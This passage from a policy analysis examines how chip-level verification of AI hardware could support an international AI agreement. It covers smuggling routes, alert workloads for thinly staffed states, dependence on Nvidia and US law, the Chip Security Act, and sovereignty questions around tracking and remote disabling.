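Many of these chips passed through third countries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which is very little compared with Epoch AI's total, but Kondi considers the findings an undercount.

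Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap could reflect smuggling, but it could also have other causes, so it is only a lead. An analyst can find such a gap by comparing two public databases, though it would be harder to see for a country whose customs service records exports badly.

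Chips built for verification would only partly help with monitoring shipments, because they send no signals in transit. The verifier would learn that something had gone wrong only when the expected first reply didn't arrive, perhaps weeks later. Someone in the transit country would then have to find out which freight company had handled the shipment.

### Twenty alerts a day

Suppose a state has 20,000 registered chips, a verifier checks each of them once a day, and the check wrongly flags a compliant chip 0.1 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, and the error rate is optimistic for a country with poor internet routes.

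20,000 × 0.001 = 20 false alerts a day, or 7,300 a year

If the automatic system raises 7,300 alerts a year and each takes two hours to resolve, with a call to the operator and a check of the records, the work comes to 14,600 hours, or about nine full-time officials working 1,600 hours a year. Counting all 20,000 chips by hand every 90 days, at ten minutes per chip, would take about 13,300 hours a year. The automatic system would detect a missing chip much sooner, but it would not save the state any labour.

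Measuring again would not clear every false alert, because errors are not independent. A permanent detour in the network, for example, will produce the same bad reading tomorrow. If errors were independent, a second check would wrongly flag only one chip in a million, and the state would see a false alert about once every 50 days. A reasonable guess might be that the verifier could clear nine alerts in ten from abroad by repeating the measurement and looking at the route. The state would be left with two alerts a day, which would take 1,460 hours a year to resolve, a job for one person. The amount of work the state saves therefore depends at least as much on who resolves the alerts as on the chips.

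Grouping alerts by site would help too. If a power cut silences 4,000 chips in one building, the verifier can account for them all with one telephone call. Chips that go silent individually are harder to account for. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. If 5 percent of the 20,000 chips were switched off on a given day, the verifier would have 1,000 silent chips to account for. Owners could declare idle chips in advance, but this would add paperwork, and a smuggler could falsely declare smuggled chips idle.

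If thieves took five servers in separate incidents over the year, an official would receive five genuine alerts among about 7,300 false ones. A stolen server would keep failing its checks day after day, which would help the official distinguish it from most innocent faults. The official would still need the time and authority to go and look.

### What the American case suggests

The United States also wants chips to do more of the checking, partly because it is short of staff. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the "extremely constrained resources" of the Bureau of Industry and Security make it nearly impossible to crack down on smuggling. For the same reason, Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that private companies could carry out alongside the bureau, without a large increase in government staff. Independent auditors could take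 on some of the checks, but the system for accrediting them does not yet exist.

The White House has been considering both software and physical tracking, its science adviser Michael Kratsios told Bloomberg, according to Tom's Hardware. Supporters of the Chip Security Act make the staffing argument. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says location checks would let the bureau concentrate its limited resources on smuggling, and AI Frontiers describes the alerts as a way to direct investigators to suspicious cases. The CSET cost comparison supports their argument on cost. If the richest country finds it too expensive to track chips with people alone, a poorer state is unlikely to manage it.

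Everyone in this debate assumes there are investigators to direct. CSIS argues that hardware requirements cannot replace enforcement based on intelligence, and calls for more investigators, including some posted to transit countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Avellar and Grunewald likewise say their methods detect violations but do not enforce the rules by themselves.

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes two sets of arrests in March 2026. One was in the Super Micro case, which involved $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, an FBI investigation led to three arrests over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The buyers allegedly signed false statements that the servers were not going to China. A location check might have flagged the servers after delivery, but prosecutors would still need witnesses, messages and bank records to prove in court who signed the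 statements and that the signers knew they were false.

A low-capacity state would need a modest version of the same enforcement system, perhaps just a few police officers who can obtain a search warrant quickly and a judge who understands the new law. A treaty body could lend it technical experts, but probably not judges.

### Three states

How much a state gains depends on what it has to watch. The following table applies the assumptions used above to three imaginary states. Manual counts happen every 90 days and take ten minutes per chip. Automatic checks run once a day, and 0.1 percent of them give false alerts. Nine in ten of those alerts are cleared from abroad, and each of the rest takes two hours.

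| | No AI data centre | One foreign-run site | Many sites, thin administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered chips | 0 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Counting by hand, hours a year | 0 | about 1,330 | about 13,300 |
| Resolving alerts, hours a year | 0 | about 150 | about 1,460 |
| Hours saved | 0 | about 1,180 | about 11,840 |
| Main work left | Showing that there are no chips; watching transit trade | Right of entry; knowing who controls the site | Hidden clusters, resale, old chips, prosecutions |

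Verification built into chips saves no work for a state without an AI data centre, because the state has no chips to send attestations. It still needs the law, the contact office and a way to check that no university or bank has 16 H100s. If it has a busy port, smugglers may also move chips through it. The hardware would start to help when the state bought its first chips, which could arrive already registered.

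For a state with one foreign-run site, the hardware saves less than one year of an official's work. The greater benefit is evidence that does not depend wholly on the operator, which has all the logs and better engineers than the ministry. Liu and Turobov (2026) stress in *AI supply chain country report* that hosting a foreign-owned activity does not in itself give a government control over it. Vietnam, for example, hosts four of the supply-chain activities they track, but its own firms are linked to only one. If attestations went straight to an outside verifier, the host would rely less on the operator's word, though it would still have to let inspectors into the site.

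Exporters' reports could supply most of the registry for such a site. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. If a treaty gave host governments copies of these reports, an official could check the site against a list of deliveries.

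The state with many sites saves ten times as many hours, equal to more than seven full-time jobs. It also has the most work left to do, because its chips change owners, its small clusters cannot be seen from above, and its few investigators would have to choose between following up alerts and searching for chips that never send alerts.

Malaysia is the nearest real example, although its administration is far more capable than the imaginary one. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force with the digital minister (Fortune, 2025). Twenty months later, the US commerce secretary still counted Malaysia among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule, the Bureau of Industry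 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements. A thinly staffed government with as many data centres would find it hard to show that it was not tolerating evasion.

The hardware saves the most hours for the state with many sites, but it is more likely to make joining possible for the state with one site, which then needs only a few laws and a handful of officials. In the state with many sites, the hardware may remove most of the routine work and still leave more investigation than the administration can handle.

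Most countries probably resemble the state that gains least, since about 160 of them have no known cloud region with AI chips. Cheap electricity may not soon change that. In a World Bank study, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in AI computing for 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because everyone pays the world price for hardware. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap power. Attestations might reassure a foreign customer about where the chips are and what software they run, but the customer would also want stable rules and contracts that a court will enforce.

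## Dependence on chipmakers and their governments

A verifier that accepts a chip's report also trusts the chipmaker, the company that designs and sells the chip. The chipmaker vouches for the signing key, writes the code that the chip loads first, and decides how long to support both. A low-capacity state can do without its own cryptographers only if someone else does this work, and for most AI chips a US company bound by US law does it.

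### What the chipmaker supplies

During production, the chipmaker issues each chip a certificate, a statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model. The chipmaker signs these certificates with its own master key. Anyone who held that key could certify a chip that does not exist, then use a cheap computer to send reports that appear to come from it.

The chip also runs only firmware (its built-in software) signed by the chipmaker. This prevents an owner from loading a version that undercounts operations, but it also means that nobody can fix a firmware mistake without the chipmaker's signature.

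To check an attestation, a verifier needs the chipmaker's list of withdrawn certificates and the hash of the correct firmware. Nvidia supplies both from its own servers and offers a service that performs the whole check. Members would also need the chipmaker to keep fixing security flaws and supporting older models, which costs it money long after the sale.

| Service | The company makes an error | It refuses | It goes out of business | Its government orders it to stop |
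|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and certificates | A leaked master key lets others invent chips | New chips cannot join the scheme | Old certificates still work; nobody issues new ones | It withdraws valid certificates, so honest chips look fake |
| Signed firmware | One bad update affects every chip of a model | The treaty's counters never reach the chips | The last version stays, flaws included | Chips in one country keep an outdated version |
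| Confirmation service | An outage leaves all reports unconfirmed at once | Verifiers need their own way to check | The outage becomes permanent | The servers stop answering one country |
| Security fixes | The hole stays open after the update | Reports from the affected chips lose their value | Nobody else can sign a fix | Known holes stay open in one country |
| Support for old models | An update breaks older chips | Owners buy new chips or accept more inspections | Old chips gradually become unverifiable | Working chips become legacy chips early |

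Intel and AMD have already declined to fix the flaw that the TEE.fail attack exploits, and the attestation used by Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not cover the H100.

Government orders to chipmakers are also plausible. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the MATCH Act, a bill on the machines that make advanced chips. Under its current text, which negotiators softened from an outright ban, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. If the US can impose this requirement on a Dutch company, it could presumably also control an American company's firmware updates.

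Losing the confirmation service would quickly affect a small state. Suppose the state has 2,000 chips at one site when a company abroad shuts down the servers that run the service. If another member then raises a concern, the 2025 draft agreement gives the state five days to explain. Counting the chips by hand at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, or nine people working eight-hour days for all five days. The state joined on the understanding that it would not need those people. Without them, the owner could have to switch the chips off under the draft's rule on inadequate monitoring.

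### Few designers and fewer factories

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provided much of the rest. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced chips that these three companies design. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processors.

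A common standard looks feasible only because so few companies design and make AI chips. If three design companies adopted it, the standard could cover most new computing power, and a treaty body could monitor production with inspectors at a handful of plants. If there were hundreds of suppliers, bringing them under one scheme would take far longer, and small states would have to deal with many kinds of report.

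A flaw in one company's root of trust could also discredit the reports from more than half of the world's AI computing power. In a country with a single data centre, the flaw would often affect all of the country's AI computing power.

Google and Amazon pose a different problem because they run many of their chips in their own data centres. The company that puts the keys in those chips is then also the company being checked. A host government would get little independent evidence from such a data centre unless someone else controlled part of the root of trust.

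A scheme that only US companies joined would not cover chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei, and US policy will probably enlarge the market for those chips. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another of the pending bills, would bar sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. Faisal also reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. An agreement that included China would need Chinese companies to issue keys and publish firmware hashes under the same standard. Each side would also need a reason to trust the other's keys, and Chinese officials have already accused Nvidia of building back doors into its chips.

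Until the two sides settle that, a treaty would have to treat Chinese chips much like legacy chips and check them with cameras, seals and inspectors. A poorer country might buy Chinese chips to save money or to avoid relying on an American company. It would then need more administrative capacity to join than a neighbour that bought from Nvidia.

### The US Chip Security Act

Congress is close to writing one version of this dependence into law. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, but it would apply to advanced AI chips sent to any foreign country.

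The most detailed text considered here is a redraft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It would have the Department of Commerce require location verification for exported chips, and an exporter could satisfy the requirement with any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certification by a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips
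- ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server
- another method that Commerce judges able to establish a chip's location "with significant confidence"

An exporter could therefore comply without giving a chip any new ability to report on itself. Certification means trusting an American operator's inventory, provided that Commerce finds the operator keeps secure control of the chips. A US cloud company operating in a low-capacity state could use this method, but a local university or ministry could not. The host state might then have good technical evidence about its smallest cluster but have to rely on a company's signed statement about its largest.

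According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original bill gave exporters 180 days to comply. The redraft gives them a year. During that year, the Commerce Department would study stronger mechanisms, and it would then have up to two years to require any it found appropriate. If Congress passed this text at the end of 2026, location checks would be compulsory by the end of 2027 and any stronger mechanisms by the end of 2029. Chips already abroad would be unaffected until someone transferred them.

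The redraft appears to remove a study of how to verify what chips are computing. An arms-control agreement would need that study more than an export-control agency does, since the agency mainly wants to know whether the chips have reached China.

Exporters would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department could also record each chip's location and current user, which would create a registry covering much of the world but built for one government's purposes. Host governments would have no right to see it, though a treaty could arrange for them to receive the entries for chips they host.

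The redraft does not direct Commerce to require location hardware on chips or mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area). These clauses limit only what the act orders. They do not forbid chipmakers from adding a kill switch or prevent Congress from passing another law.

Bill Foster, one of the act's co-sponsors, plans to propose a kill switch. The bill he intends to introduce in the new year would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A country that bought chips because the current bill doesn't require a kill switch might not be reassured for long.

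The redraft would also let Commerce waive any of the act's requirements if foreign chips, such as Chinese ones, were undermining the act's goals. Each year Commerce would compare US chips with foreign competitors, and it could extend US export rules to foreign-made products through a foreign direct product rule. If that did not solve the problem, it could issue a waiver after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Location checks could therefore lapse because a competitor was selling untracked chips, and a treaty that relied on those checks would lose that evidence even if its members had complied.

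The bill could also benefit importing countries, because the Commerce Department would recommend where it could loosen export controls for chips with approved protection. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without location checks, the bureau must either restrict exports broadly or accept large-scale diversion. A small state that Washington regards as a smuggling risk may be able to buy chips in quantity only if they report their location.

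The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later substitute text for the act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July, supporters expected to attach the act to the Senate's annual defence bill, as the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed.

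On 4 December 2026 the act was not yet law, and Faisal reported that congressional leaders would probably release the combined defence bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably pass with this one. The final details may differ from the 2025 redraft, but the act still seems to allow a choice of methods, since Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

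### What the industry and Nvidia have said

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview published on 12 November, that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that "they never put anything in writing", which Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm his account.

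Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only account of these conversations. But his account became easier to believe 18 days after the interview appeared, when Nvidia made its own tracking software compulsory for many foreign customers. The association may still be right about difficult cases, because catching an owner who has prepared for the check is much harder than finding the rough location of a cooperative customer's chips.

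Industry groups also fear that tracking would cost American companies sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis disputed this in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, arguing that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. The three companies develop location technology and acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which cites NBC's coverage. Their argument could still be right, but a government choosing a verification system should get its advice elsewhere.

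The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips run, including those of allied countries. Any extra code that answers outside messages carries this risk. The redraft reduces it by accepting audits and not requiring new hardware, but the methods that add the least risk also give a distant verifier the weakest evidence.

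Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor how their chips performed, but its purpose has changed within a year. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Faisal reports that the software can also track processors for US government audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no date by which foreign cloud companies must start using it.

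Nvidia now sets other conditions besides tracking. It reportedly wants foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). It also reportedly asks such companies for customer lists before allocating any chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing *The Information*). Nvidia has not published its customer-list requirements.

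Some of this enforces US law. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, data centres abroad need a US licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 750 H100s. Processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia plans to apply the rule to GPU servers worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

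Relying on Nvidia is attractive to a government with few staff because the company collects customer lists and monitors sites that the government could not monitor itself. But Nvidia answers to its shareholders and the US government, and it can change its terms without asking the countries where the chips are.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He said the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but also described how hard it is to follow chips through a supply chain of computer makers, data centres and cloud companies (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

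His account of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the unexplained gap of about 50,000 GPUs, is more useful for judging Nvidia as a verifier. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Mollman reports that Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes there. Huang still told senators that he believes Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. A treaty body's inspector would have treated the boxes as grounds for a challenge inspection, but Nvidia was inspecting a customer and could only stop selling to it.

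Huang had also had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He denied giving her confidential information, but an independent verifier would have had to keep him off the case. He had recently resigned and then returned as chief executive, and according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, he discussed his return with President Trump. Other treaty members might worry that a company this close to its government would receive informal requests from it as well as orders.

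### Reducing the dependence

Open designs for the root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, would let engineers in any country look for flaws and hidden functions before the chip went into production. Someone would still have to open a sample of finished chips to check that the factory had followed the design. The chipmaker would also keep full control over updates if the design accepted only its signature.

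Requiring two signatures on firmware would reduce dependence on the chipmaker. The chipmaker, the treaty body and an independent laboratory could each hold a key, and the chip would accept only firmware that at least two of them had signed. The chipmaker could not install a version that misreports on its own, and the other two could keep issuing fixes if it went bankrupt. Chipmakers would probably resist, since two outsiders could change their product without their consent. Urgent fixes would also have to wait for a second signature, so the treaty body would need engineers on call who understood each chip.

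Having several vendors under one standard would protect the agreement as a whole better than it would protect any one small member. If the country with 2,000 chips bought half from each of two companies, a failure at one would still leave it with 1,000 chips to count by hand. It would also have to maintain two sets of spare parts and two kinds of software, which would strain a small technical staff. The standard would help the country more when it replaced its chips, because it could change suppliers without changing how the chips are checked. The vendors might still share a factory or a flawed open design, so one problem could affect several of them at once.

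Independent auditors could watch how a chipmaker issues keys, which nobody outside the company sees now. Web browsers already expect the organisations that certify websites to record their certificates in public logs, and a chipmaker could do the same for its chips. If a plant finished 10,000 chips and the log held 10,050 certificates, auditors would ask about the extra 50. Verifiers would reject any chip whose certificate was missing from the log. The log would not reveal a copied key, because two machines using the same key would present the same valid certificate. Auditors would therefore also have to see how the plant creates keys and whether it keeps copies. Treaty members should pay the auditors, because auditors paid by the chipmaker would have a reason to be lenient.

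The cheapest remedy is to let any member check attestations without the chipmaker's servers. A verifier needs the public half of the master key, the chips' certificates, the list of withdrawn certificates and the hashes of approved firmware. None of these has to be secret. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. At two kilobytes each, certificates for all of them would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The treaty body could keep and publish a copy, and several members could each run the checking software and compare results.

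If the treaty body held its own copy of the chipmaker's certificates, it could still check chips already in use during an outage at the chipmaker, or after a government ordered the chipmaker to stop answering requests from one country. It could also keep its own list of compromised keys, so it would not have to wait for the chipmaker to withdraw them. But the copy would go out of date, because new chips need new certificates and new flaws need fixes signed by the chipmaker.

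A low-capacity state could ask for the certificates as a condition of buying the chips, but it would have little bargaining power while demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply. The members of an agreement would have to insist on the certificates together, preferably before the companies finish designing the chips.

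## Sovereignty: who sees the data, sets the rules and can switch chips off

Even a state with its own copy of the chipmaker's certificates would be letting outsiders monitor computers on its territory. Its government might object to foreigners knowing where its chips are and how heavily they are used, or being able to turn them off. It might also resent following rules that others wrote, especially if the countries that make the chips did not monitor their own. People tend to call all these objections "sovereignty", but a design that addresses one may not address the others.

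### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded documents and an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a system). The regulator cited unnamed US experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking features in exported chips. It acted under China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

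Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

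Despite the denial, by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent a range of firms notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to anonymous sources cited in *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

The regulator treated tracking and remote shutdown as a single danger, but Transformer points out that tracking a chip by timing its replies requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Transformer adds that Nvidia also sees tracking and shutdown as one problem, because either could make customers abroad lose trust in the company.

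Beijing may also have had commercial motives. CSIS notes that Beijing has used US export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies. It also hasn't shut Nvidia out completely. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that China had let in some of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips, though not on a large scale, and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. The security complaint may still have been sincere. China can turn chips away partly because it has companies such as Huawei, and a low-capacity state has no domestic alternative like that.

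### What outsiders learn

Daily location checks would also show how many registered chips a country has, when it adds more, and when a power cut or a broken cable takes them offline. Usage attestations could show how busy the chips are. A foreign intelligence service would want all of this information if the chips belonged to a defence ministry. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist writing in Tech Policy Press, warned that tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations" instead of protecting them.

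Supporters of the US Chip Security Act answer that companies would hold the data. The CAIS Action Fund says government agencies would get no live feed, and companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may satisfy an American customer, but a government in Africa or Southeast Asia would still have its data held by a US company that may pass it on. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026 that the company was "firmly committed to sharing information and working together with the US government" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). CSET recommends a third-party operator to avoid conflicts of interest, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security would certify it.

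Collecting less data is a better answer. Timing locates a chip much less precisely than GPS, but IAPS judged it precise enough for export controls. The verifier could go further and record only whether a chip is in the declared country. The United States has used a test of this kind. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the bureau made one type of export authorisation conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had not left the intended country.

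A test that reveals only which country a chip is in protects privacy more in some countries than in others. At its best accuracy of about 32 km, timing places a chip in a circle of roughly 3,200 square kilometres. Uganda covers about 241,000 square kilometres, so naming only the country is some 75 times less precise. But if a country has only one AI data centre, everyone can guess where the chip is. A country-level test would also miss chips moved to an undeclared warehouse in another city in the same country.

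The 2025 draft agreement requires a register of sites anyway, so who can read the register matters more to a small state than whether one exists. The treaty body could keep the addresses and chip counts confidential and tell other members only whether a country's chips had passed their checks.

Reports on how chips are used can also reveal little. Aarne and Petrie stress that the owner of a FlexHEG device would always know which claim it was verifying and could refuse. In their example, a biology laboratory that analyses dangerous data could prove, without revealing its analysis, that it was not training a powerful AI model on the data, provided that other measures kept the data in the building. In practice, a small state that refused a request would have to explain itself to the other members, so the right to refuse is worth more if the treaty lists in advance what verifiers may ask.

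### Who can switch a chip off

A foreign power that could disable a country's AI chips could stop a hospital's diagnostic service or a tax office's work during an unrelated dispute. Ansari calls such concentrated authority a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable, and therefore rates remote disabling as politically speculative.

Nvidia's opposition to kill switches gives only limited reassurance to states that import its chips, because Huang also told the senators that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility "is to comply fully". The Chip Security Act does not require kill switches, but a later law could.

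The simplest protection is an agreement under which chips report and nobody can disable them. Other members would respond to a violation by political means, such as sanctions or a halt to chip sales. Aarne and Petrie examine whether two rival blocs would keep to such an agreement. In their model, continued cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement first pays only when

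1.5 × (1 − 0.1) × w > 1

where w is the chance that the first to break it wins the race, assuming there is no catastrophe. That requires w to be above 74 percent. Reports that expose cheating quickly should keep w closer to 50 percent, because the other side can respond at once.

The result depends on the assumptions, and the threshold falls to 56 percent if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5. Even so, Aarne and Petrie think a reporting agreement would probably be more stable than one that the chips enforce. If chips enforced the rules, a state that secretly learned to unlock its own could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked. The argument also matters to low-capacity states, although they are not in this race, because if it is right, the great powers may not need an off switch in everybody's chips.

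Reporting does little about chips that disappear, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a government might let chips "go missing" on purpose. They suggest denying operating licences to missing chips. A treaty could allow this only for chips that the host country has itself reported lost. However, a dishonest host would not report them, and whoever issues the licences could still stop any chip that needs one.

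The number of signatures a licence needs determines how many governments must refuse to sign before the chips stop. If n governments hold signing keys and renewing a licence takes k signatures, the chips stop once n − k + 1 governments refuse. If there were seven signatories (the United States, China and five regional groups of importing states), 8 − k refusals would stop the chips.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Who could stop an importer's chips |
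|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | Any signatory, including the United States or China alone |
| 4 | 4 | The United States and China, if two importing groups join them |
| 1 | 7 | All seven together, including the importer's own group |

Aarne and Petrie mention a version in which a chip needs a licence from only one of a set of major states, so it could be disabled only if all of them agreed. Adding importers to the set would protect them further. But if one signature were enough, a regional group could shield a member that was cheating. Requiring four of seven signatures seems a reasonable compromise, although the United States and China may reject it because the five importing groups could keep chips running even if both objected. A small state would also have to persuade its own group. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a shared arrangement in detail.

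Aarne and Petrie describe a fallback in which a chip whose licence has expired is restricted rather than disabled. Sufficiently small clusters could still run any program, and models previously approved as safe could keep answering questions. The hospital could then go on using its diagnostic model during a dispute between governments. This fallback would be very hard to build into early versions, so at first an importer would be safer insisting on chips that only report.

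### Rules written elsewhere

Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China are at first the only members of the Executive Council, so other states would join an organisation that those two powers run. With FlexHEG devices, rule changes could reach a country as firmware updates. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update expires after a limited time, such as three months, and the device then locks unless the owner installs a new one. A government that disliked an update could delay it only until the old one expired.

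There are good reasons to keep the number of rule-makers small. In this design, each approver, a government or group of governments with a veto, must sign every new rule. Adding approvers slows decisions, and AI develops quickly enough for delay to be dangerous. The approver most willing to take risks also ends up setting the limit for all.

Giving every state one vote would create a different problem. If all 193 UN members joined and rules needed a two-thirds majority, 129 votes would pass a rule and 65 would block it. About 160 members have no known cloud region with AI chips, so together they could write the rules for the countries that have one. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto in any voting system, since the others could otherwise collude against them.

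One proposal is for smaller states to form a bloc and act as one collective approver. This seems the most realistic way to give importers some control. A majority of approvers could extend the existing rules during a disagreement, so a single veto would not shut down the world's chips. The bloc could block rules that hurt its members, but it could not set rules by itself. Its members would also disagree, because a country full of foreign data centres and a country with none have different interests.

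Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. A buyer would know the worst terms it could face. But members could not tighten a limit when developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, and owners could refuse updates that fix security flaws. An agreement meant to last would probably need the collective veto instead, and a written commitment to use the system only against threats to international security.

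### Makers and importers

The Chip Security Act would monitor a chip sent to Uganda but not an identical one that stays in the United States. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) covers products "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". About 72 percent of the world's recent AI computing power is in the United States, so the law would leave most of the capacity to develop dangerous AI unmonitored.

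The law's defenders can fairly say that it is meant to stop smuggling, and that American police and courts can already reach chips in Virginia. That defense would not work for an AI treaty, whose purpose is to find dangerous training wherever it happens. The remedy is equal monitoring, in which every member's chips send the same reports to the same verifier. The United States would then supply roughly 72 percent of the reports, and a typical low-capacity state a tiny fraction of 1 percent.

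Military data centres would show how equally the monitoring applied to different states. Aarne and Petrie think these sites could take part while staying disconnected from outside networks, releasing only short statements of compliance. If the great powers exempted their military sites instead, importers could reasonably ask to exempt theirs, and the exempt sites would be attractive places to hide a forbidden run.

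Countries that make chips could also gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the monitoring device, which importers can't do. No country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips today, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that members might deliberately keep it that way. Treating importers equally therefore includes inspecting chip factories, even if the importers never send inspectors themselves.

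### What importing governments want

China has objected publicly, but there is less evidence about other importers, and most of it is indirect. CSIS, an American think tank, predicts that governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for alternatives if US chips come with embedded monitoring, which could benefit European and Israeli chipmakers.

CSIS cites decisions by Spain, Portugal and Switzerland to walk back or reconsider purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because of concern about US control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for autonomy also played a part, so these decisions show only that remote control can worry even friendly governments. The three countries could choose other aircraft, whereas a buyer of advanced AI chips has few other suppliers.

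Through its 2025 task force on Nvidia shipments, Malaysia cooperated with tracking by officials, but it is unclear whether Malaysia would accept tracking built into the chips.

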